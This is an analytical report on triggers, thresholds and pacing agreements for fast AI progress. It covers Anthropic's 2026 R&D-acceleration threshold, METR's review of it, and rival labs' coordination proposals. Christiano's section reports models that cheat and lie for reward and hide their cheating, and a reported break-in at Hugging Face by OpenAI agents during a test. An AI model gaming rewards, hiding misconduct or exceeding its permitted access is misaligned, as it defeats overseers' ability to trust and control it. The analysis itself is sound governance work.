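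A second measure can reduce false alarms. If two measures had the error rates above and independent errors, waiting for both to go off would raise the probability of danger after an alarm to 90%, but would miss 19% of the dangerous futures instead of 10%. Acting when either one went off would miss only 1%, but more than half of the alarms would be false. The ministry could therefore open its testing unit when either alarm goes off and slow development only when both do. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because two tests of AI often share the same faults.

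Humanitarian organisations face a similar problem when they pay out aid based on a forecast. When forecasts showed severe floods coming down the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in July 2020, the World Food Programme used a two-stage trigger. A forecast about ten days ahead started preparations, and a more reliable one about five days ahead released the money. More than 23,000 households received around $53 each, most of them before the flood peaked.

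*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared recipients with similar households that did not get the money. During the flood, recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on costly terms. Because the comparison households received nothing, the main result is stronger evidence for giving cash in a flood than for giving it early rather than late.

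The two stages are worth copying. A ministry could use a low threshold to start recruiting staff and drafting orders, which would waste little if the alarm were false, and a higher one to impose restrictions. But the flood forecasters could check their trigger against records of many earlier floods. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so a ministry's estimates of its false-alarm rate will be guesses for some time.

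### Laws that start on a fixed date

Most AI laws start on a date that legislators chose in advance, whatever AI can do by then. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The table shows how much AI's time horizon would grow between the start of December 2026 and each date, assuming the Illinois audits start in January.

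| Law | Starts | Growth at a 7-month doubling time | Growth at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| First high-risk duties, European Union | December 2027 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Audits, Illinois | 2028 | 3.6 times | 9.5 times |
| Remaining high-risk duties, European Union | August 2028 | 7 times | 32 times |

If Lifland and colleagues are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, only the New York law is sure to apply before it does. The European delay matters less for that milestone than it might seem from the dates, because the high-risk duties cover how people use AI and would mostly not apply to a company automating its own research. The Illinois audits are closer to what the ministry needs. In November 2026, Mother Jones wrote that independent auditing requirements were still slowly taking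 shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress.

If the 2050 forecast is right, the same dates leave more than 20 years to spare, and companies could fairly complain about paying for audits long before the danger exists. A legislature could answer both concerns by passing the law now and letting a trigger bring its powers into force. If a law takes two years to pass and implement, the lead-time rule sets the threshold at 15 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and at two and a half hours if it is four months. If the law has already passed and companies need only 60 days' notice, the threshold rises to between 100 and 131 hours.

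## A threshold put to the test at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for when AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically. In the summer of 2026, the company's models came so close to this threshold that informed people disagreed about whether they had crossed it. Anthropic wrote the threshold, held most of the evidence and made the first judgement.

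### What the threshold requires

Anthropic calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026 as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

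The factor of two therefore applies to total progress. On this wording, AI has to be a plausible cause of the speed-up, but it does not have to double the pace by itself. If progress were 2.1 times as fast as before and AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress only 1.88 times as fast, but Anthropic would still have crossed the threshold.

The threshold is also very different from the speedup in Anthropic researchers' own work. Cotra explains why with a rough model. Models improve through more training compute and better software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour, and somewhat more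 once the easy ideas run out. Cotra guesses about 10 times as much. That is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported in informal polls, although the match could be luck. The Indian Express notes that staff had reported half that gain a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects AI's ability to improve itself may start to become a problem at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". METR almost certainly means this doubling by its "early warning threshold", because it used the phrase when reviewing the part of Anthropic's report that compares the speed-up with a factor of two. A company can therefore cross the threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

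Anthropic plans to have tighter security and monitoring by that point, but this is less than it once promised. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, so crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development or deployment.

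### What Anthropic published in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. The company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It rated the risk from automated research as low, but said it was less confident than before. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its models did too well on them for the scores to be informative.

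The report also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report in which it was less sure of its position. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company's central estimate was just below two and that it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From the figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

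Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, but it was a poor guide for anyone planning around the threshold, because "not yet by a factor of 2" fits a speed-up of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97. METR reasonably suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two would have been more informative.

### What followed in the autumn

Anthropic's later system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, gave lower figures than its private central estimate in August, which was just short of two. thezvi cites at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Someone who read only the public documents would have thought Anthropic was approaching the threshold gradually. The figures may come from different methods, so they do not show that progress slowed after August.

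According to Cotra, Anthropic warned in its S-1 in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An S-1 is the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if the filing is misleading, which may explain why Anthropic was franker there than in August.

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of the speed-up along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. ETV Bharat quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

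Cotra went further the next day. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, so she had the same evidence as any other outsider. She read METR as finding that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was now the main reason, which meets both conditions. Her reading is fair for October, when there were more capable models to measure, and it is compatible with METR's more cautious verdict on July. But "roughly doubled" could mean 1.9 times or 2.1 times, so it does not settle whether progress had fully doubled.

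Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly" how much AI was speeding up research. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

### A 37% chance of having crossed

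The dispute is partly about what to do when an estimate falls just short of a threshold. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As an illustration, suppose the uncertainty about the true figure is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The chance that it exceeds 2 then follows in four steps:

- The centre of the curve is ln 1.9 = 0.642.
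- A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) ÷ 3.92 = 0.159.
- The threshold, ln 2 = 0.693, is (0.693 − 0.642) ÷ 0.159 = 0.32 standard deviations above the centre.
- About 37% of a bell curve lies above that point.

At a best estimate of 1.9, Anthropic does nothing if its rule is to act only when the best estimate reaches 2. If its rule is to act whenever the chance of having crossed the threshold is at least 10%, it should already have acted, because with the same spread that chance reaches 10% at a best estimate of 1.63. The table applies both rules to the 2026 figures, assuming that each figure is as uncertain as METR's.

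| Best estimate | Where it comes from | Chance the true figure exceeds 2 | Act when the best estimate reaches 2? | Act at a 10% chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | Private report, August | 46% | No | Yes |
| 1.5 or more | Opus 5.5 | At least 4% | No | Not at 1.5 |
| 1.7 | Haiku 5.5 | 15% | No | Yes |
| 1.9 | METR, November | 37% | No | Yes |

By the cost-loss rule, acting at a 10% probability is worthwhile if the action costs less than a tenth of the harm it would avoid. Better protection against theft, which Anthropic will need soon anyway, could well meet that condition. A long pause in training is much less likely to meet it.

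The 37% depends on several assumptions, so it is not a finding about Anthropic. METR's interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, with its midpoint at 2.05. A planner who centred the curve there would get 56%, and would then act even under the rule based on the best estimate.

Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of analysis, which could move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

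The threshold also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 10% above that average, progress would have to reach 2.2 on METR's scale. But AI was already helping programmers by 2025, so a baseline from before that help might be slower than METR's, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

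A stricter policy might require AI alone to double the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, total progress would have to be 1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for half, it would have to be three times as fast.

| Change to the calculation | Chance of having crossed |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Centre the curve on the middle of the interval | 56% |
| Fastest earlier rate was 10% above METR's baseline | 18% |
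| AI alone must double the pace, and causes 80% of the extra speed | 14% |
| AI alone must double the pace, and causes half of the extra speed | Under 1% |
| Best estimate is 1.4, from all developers' models | 1% |

The choice of analysis matters more than the statistical error. Even so, a planner who acts at a 10% chance would not need much confidence in the 1.9 estimate. If the planner gave 1.9 a 25% probability of being the right estimate and 1.4 a 75% probability, the overall chance would still be about 10%.

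None of these figures accounts for the kind of progress METR measured. METR looked at well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities. METR warned that it could be overstating the acceleration if other abilities are improving more slowly.

### Who holds the data and who decides

Outsiders could not have made these calculations in August, because Model 2 was in use only inside Anthropic and they could not test it. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

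METR could see those models' scores but did not run the tests itself. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews, that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. An independent review of a company's data is much better than none, but it would not catch a fault in how the company ran its tests.

Anthropic also controls the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes to its policy since the previous report. Within weeks of that change, the company judged itself to be just below the new threshold. Revising it can be reasonable, since a threshold that nobody can measure ought to change, and Anthropic's policy page (2026) calls for risk governance to be "iterative". But when the same company sets the threshold, judges how close it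 is and announces the result, outsiders cannot tell whether a revision is sensible or merely convenient. It would help if each change took effect only after the next report, so that Anthropic first had to judge itself by the old threshold.

Outside review has some influence. METR (2026) published a review of the February risk report, then an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But reviewers can only persuade, so even if METR called a threshold crossing plausible in November, Anthropic was free to carry on as though it had not happened.

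In August, Anthropic believed the figure was probably below two but might be above it, and publicly treated that as a "no". If its policy had set in advance a probability, such as 10% or 30%, at which the threshold would count as crossed, the same belief would have led to a definite answer. McCandlish and METR could then have argued about the estimate, which evidence can improve, instead of about how sure Anthropic needed to be.

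### The dispute over redaction

Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence and told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish added that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would make the risks METR worries about worse. He said he believed Anthropic had got this trade-off right and that the company was still weighing it.

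His argument has some force, because if a particular way of using AI has helped double Anthropic's pace, rivals could copy it and everyone would have less time to prepare. But outsiders cannot tell which hidden passages are dangerous and which are merely valuable. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

Redaction makes this threshold especially hard for outsiders to verify. They can debate the pace of progress because METR was able to publish the benchmark trend. But they can hardly check whether AI caused it, since Anthropic wanted to hide the causes, and Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are redacted. Half of the threshold therefore depends on evidence that Anthropic has an ongoing reason to keep secret.

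One remedy is to base the trigger on total progress alone. Faster progress leaves less time for safeguards whatever the cause, and outsiders could check the result more easily. But a speed-up from a burst of hiring should fade, while one from AI could compound, so a trigger that ignored the cause would produce more false alarms.

Another remedy is to let more people see the evidence without publishing it. A government institute could read the full assessment, which is about 100 pages long, and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, without giving rivals anything to copy. thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be a more forceful way to get the same evidence, and it would need strict rules against leaks.

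METR's terms did protect readers in one respect, by allowing it to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. A review from October shows how much reviewers' freedom to publish can depend on what they see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their work entirely but redacted nothing. They had read only the company's internal risk report. The METR team that spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data could publish a much smaller share of what it learned, though it learned far more.

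The delay would have mattered if the ministry had been waiting for Anthropic's threshold to be crossed before starting work on its small testing unit, which takes 12 months to open. On 14 August it would have read "not yet", and on 5 November it would have learned that the threshold might already have been crossed in August. If Anthropic had published its private estimate, a ministry willing to act on a 10% chance could have started in August and opened the unit 83 days sooner. At METR's fastest measured rate, the length of task that AI can complete almost doubles in that time.

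## Agreement between rivals who hold different forecasts

Anthropic's threshold covers only Anthropic. If the company had decided in August 2026 that it had crossed it and had slowed down, its competitors could have carried on at full speed. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop the most capable AI systems, usually requires an agreement, and the parties may disagree by decades about when the danger will arrive.

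### A pacing game

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented.

| One developer's choice | Payoff if progress is slow | Payoff if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Paces, and its rival does too | 2 | 2 |
| Paces alone | −1 | −10 |
| Races | 3 | −10 |

The −10 stands for a disaster that hits both developers if either races while progress is fast. A developer that paces alone loses customers and still suffers the disaster.

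Let p be the probability of fast progress and q the chance that the rival paces. Racing is worth 3(1 − p) − 10p = 3 − 13p on average. Pacing is worth 2q − (1 − q)(1 + 9p). Pacing is the better choice when

q > (4 − 4p)/(3 + 9p)

| Probability of fast progress | How sure a developer must be that its rival will pace |
|---|---|
| 5% | It never paces |
| 10% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 27% |

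A developer that puts the probability below 1 in 13, or about 8%, prefers to race even if its rival is certain to pace. Above that, its preference depends on how much it trusts its rival. At 10%, it prefers to pace only if it trusts its rival almost completely.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a different game, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The payoffs above become a prisoner's dilemma if, when progress is slow, racing against a rival that paces is worth 5 instead of 3 because the racer takes the rival's customers. At a 10% chance of fast progress, racing against a pacing rival is then worth 3.5, while pacing with it is worth only 2. Yet if both race, each gets 1.7. Trusting the rival to pace is no longer enough,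 and the developers need penalties for cheating. The profit a company can make by racing alone therefore matters as much as its forecast.

### Private beliefs and public estimates

Suppose, under the original payoffs, that both developers privately put the chance of fast progress at 30%. Each would pace if it were at least 49% sure that the other would too. But neither knows the other's forecast, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is a sceptic who puts the chance of fast progress at 5% and would never pace. Each therefore gives its rival at most a 40% chance of pacing, so both race. Each expects a payoff of −0.9, when each could have had 2 if both had paced.

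Now suppose both developers accept a published estimate of 20%, and each knows that the other accepts it. That is lower than either's private forecast, but it helps more, because each now knows that its rival would want to keep a promise to pace. A developer can work out only its own preference from a private forecast.

A public estimate does not guarantee agreement. If the published estimate is 20%, a developer that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, so somebody has to organise a joint switch away from racing. A published estimate of 5% would end an agreement between two developers who had both been worried.

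### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a similar problem in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put students in groups of ten and gave each player ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Each chip a player gave up paid everyone in the group €0.05, but if the group gave up too few, every player lost €15. Players could first exchange non-binding proposals and pledges. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200.

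Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm to cooperation.

The payoffs explain why. A player whose €1 chip completes the 150 gives up €1 and saves €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere across a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player, who also receives the €0.05 payment, and so gets back €0.20 for the €1 given up. The group as a whole gains €2 from the chip, but the player who contributes it is €0.80 worse off.

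In a second study, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that cooperation often recovered once the uncertainty was small enough. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip pays for itself when 15/w + 0.05 is greater than 1, where w is the width of the range, so the range has to be narrower than about 16 chips.

The lesson for AI is that rivals can probably cooperate while disagreeing about how terrible a disaster would be, but they will struggle if they cannot agree where it begins. Cooperation is harder with AI in other respects. Nobody can narrow the danger level to a range of about 5% either side, and some of the parties doubt that it exists, whereas the students all knew the loss was real. The students' chips were also added together, so one generous player could make up for a mean one, but a single AI developer can take everybody past the danger level.

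Unlike the students, AI companies can choose a measurable level well short of the likely danger and make that the limit, so that everyone knows where it is. But a company that crosses it faces no immediate disaster, only whatever penalty the others have arranged. Without a penalty, the known limit has much less force than the students' 150 chips.

### Agreements that start only if progress is fast

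Two parties with different forecasts can also make a contingent agreement, in which both carry on as before but promise to limit their pace of development if an agreed trigger occurs. A party that doubts progress will be fast expects to have to keep this promise rarely, if ever, so it expects to give up little by agreeing. A party that fears fast progress gets protection if it happens.

In the game, a perfect trigger gives each developer 3 if progress is slow and 2 if it is fast, which averages 3 − p. The last column of the table uses a more realistic trigger, with the error rates assumed for the ministry's alarm. This trigger goes off in time in 90% of fast futures and falsely in 15% of slow ones.

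| Probability of fast progress | Both race | Both pace now | Perfect trigger | Realistic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.35 | 2.00 | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| 30% | −0.90 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.24 |
| 50% | −3.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.83 |

A sceptic who forecasts a 5% chance and a worrier who forecasts 30% would both sign, although they could never agree to pace AI development now. The sceptic can sign without admitting that the worrier might be right.

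The deal fails at both ends of the range of forecasts. Someone who gives fast progress a 1% chance would sign only if the trigger went off falsely in fewer than 11% of slow futures, because they expect nearly all of its alarms to be false. Someone who gives it more than a 41% chance would rather pace immediately. The 41% threshold depends heavily on how often the trigger detects fast progress in time. If it detected only half of the fast futures in time, anyone above 12% would want to pace immediately.

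Measurement is the weak point, because a party that wants to keep racing can always dispute the result. Secrecy makes this easier. Outsiders could not test Anthropic's best model in August 2026, and a developer could delay an alarm by leaving its strongest system out of the results.

Defection is the deeper problem. In the game, an alarm helps to hold the agreement together. After the realistic trigger fires, the sceptic's 5% rises to 24%, and the sceptic will pace if it is 59% sure that its rival will too. But this assumes that fast progress is bad for everyone. Suppose a developer thinks that a company racing alone during fast progress would win, and gain 10 instead of losing 10. At 24%, racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 4.7 to that developer, against 2 for keeping its word, so the alarm would prompt it to race. Contingent agreements therefore work between parties who disagree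 about how likely fast progress is, but not if they disagree about whether it would be harmful or an opportunity to win.

### What the proposals of 2026 bind anyone to

In 2026 companies and governments produced a good many statements about pacing, and few obligations.

| When | What happened | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Nobody has to pause |
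| July | Employees' letter on pacing | Nobody; the signatories ask the American government to act |
| September | Amodei's three steps | Anthropic lets outside evaluators work inside the company |
| September | White House accord | Six signatories promise controls and audits, with no legal force |
| September | US-China hotline | The two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November | OpenAI's proposed common limits | Nobody, until other developers agree |

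Unlike Anthropic's old pledge, the newer style of promise depends on what rivals do. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as saying that it "expects" it would slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. This promise is contingent on rivals' behaviour instead of AI's abilities. If every developer adopted the same wording, all of them could keep racing without breaking their word, because nobody would have to go first.

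The employees' letter made private worries public, though it could not bind the companies. Its signatories included OpenAI staff, and Axios reports that one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that pacing might be needed to give society time to adapt. He said this after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. He said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

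On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access, so that somebody can check whether they keep their promises.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

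Anthropic committed only to the first. The second is legally awkward, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety. The Lawfare article argues that even perceived antitrust risk discourages such cooperation, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

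The first response was encouraging. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI said it had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that any of these companies could have slowed down at any time, and that competition, profit and President Trump's opposition were all obstacles to slowing down together.

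Evaluators have since started working inside the companies, though with less access than "employee-like" suggests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with committing to this access, but says that neither has fully provided it, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide. That weakens the step that the other two depend on.

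### The White House accord and the hotline

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of these terms limits how fast the companies develop AI.

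Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and not every company has signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so each company chooses its own auditor. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits while meeting different standards. Still, regular meetings with the president's approval give the companies a forum they previously lacked for agreeing on a shared measure.

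The arrangement with China is more limited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's steps to set up an incident hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not restrain developers in either country, and the two governments would not have to agree on a forecast to use it.

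By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. The companies had become more insistent. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. The same day, Amodei's second essay proposed five principles for a federal law, covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

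The speed limit, the most concrete of them, would bar a company from using a much more capable model to advance the next one for 60 to 90 days after training it, except for safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If a developer trained a new frontier model every 180 days and could do nothing useful during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait by 50%. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

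Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue, which will make up for some of the delay, and that the company will wait longer if it is dissatisfied with progress on security. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, so it must now justify such delays to outside shareholders. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Unlike anything in the accord, they actually slow development, but a rival cannot rely on them.

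### OpenAI's proposed common limit

OpenAI's proposal of 22 November is the closest to a contingent agreement that includes a number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki publishes perplexity scores for OpenAI's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, even though the scores help competitors see where the company stands. A model with a lower log-perplexity predicts unseen text better.

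| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass it until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Unlike most such proposals, his includes a rule for lifting the limit, but he does not say who would decide whether developers had reached the milestone.

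How soon a limit on log-perplexity would apply depends on which trend continues. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If developers starting from 0.76 set the limit at 0.70, they would reach it in under five months at the new rate and in 2.7 years at the old one. A developer that thinks the 2026 acceleration was a one-off could therefore sign expecting no restriction until about 2029, while one that expects the fast trend to last would expect a halt within months.

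But the companies would have to agree on the number, and perplexity is hard to compare between their models. AI models divide text into pieces called tokens, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 76, but the first divides it into 100 tokens and the second into 115. The error per token would be 0.76 for the first model and 0.66 for the second, so the second developer would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.70 although its model was no better. Dividing by the number of letters instead would solve this part of the problem.

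The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, which rivals cannot use unless OpenAI shares it. Zvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration may be an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample is small. The measure also leaves out improvements from later training in reasoning, so a developer held at the limit could keep making its models more capable through that training.

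*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) points out that no other developer had accepted the proposal when OpenAI published it. Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do. Amodei's second essay would let a qualified government agency set capability thresholds, but Diario TI notes that the essay contains no figures. The two companies most vocal about pacing thus agree that there should be a limit, but have yet to agree on how to measure it.

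### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its answer to *AI 2027*. The plan is a year-by-year story of how the United States and China might jointly control the pace of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes it as a wish list, not a prediction. In the story, American leaders make only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when cheating serves them.

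The two governments do not trust each other, so they make a deal that each could accept even if it expected the other to cheat:

- They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
- They trace existing chips through customer records and through the huge amounts of power that large data centres need. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
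- They move the chips into licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other side can monitor how people use them.

The remaining 1.5% limits how long the arrangement can last. Suppose some dangerous AI work would take all of China's present chips one year. With 1.5% of them it would take 67 years, but only about nine if better algorithms doubled what each chip could do every two years. The project calculates that a secret Chinese programme would take somewhat more than a decade. The plan therefore sets a middle speed for AI rather than stopping it for good, and that speed is fast enough for both countries to get what they want from the deal before it collapses. Arms control treaties have often been short-lived, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

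The plan does not require the two governments to share a forecast. China might sign because it fears losing control of AI, or simply because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. That makes Chinese agreement more plausible, but the prospect of a tie also gives an American government that expects to win a reason to refuse. The plan deals with this by assuming that American leaders will be wise, which is why Semafor says it reads "a bit like a fairy tale".

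A more practical difficulty is that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so the governments might have to start before most of them believe in the danger. Because the research is cheap, this first stage of Plan A could win support from people who would reject the rest.

### The case for slowing down now

Paul Christiano does not think the world can safely wait for a trigger. He co-invented a standard method of training AI from human feedback, led safety work at the American government's main AI agency until 2026, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In three lectures in autumn 2026, he argued, speaking for himself, that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years.

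He argues that companies train their models by rewarding high scores, which produces systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to hide it better. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. He expects AI to speed up its own development within a year or two, which would make such systems far more capable before anyone has a reliable remedy.

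Christiano would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes for much better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also says that no model or record of similar cases supports any particular number, so planners should treat his estimates as one well-informed expert's judgement.

He would slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and institutions to slow down more sharply when it matters. This closely matches the game, where a contingent agreement is attractive if its trigger works in 90% of fast futures. In 2026 there was no agreed measure, no enforcement and only partial access for evaluators, so even 50% would be optimistic. At 50%, anyone who puts the chance of fast progress above 12% should prefer to pace immediately. His case for acting now therefore depends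 less on how likely fast progress is than on whether the means to slow down later exist.

Amodei also thinks that slowing down may be more useful now than it would have been in 2023. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Christiano goes further and says that, on the present path, developers may need to stop altogether.

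### The case against pacing

Trump objects that the country in front should not slow down. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing of the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS. He sees fast progress as a prize, which is the belief that breaks a contingent agreement. Better forecasts would not change his mind, because earlier dates would only make the race more urgent.

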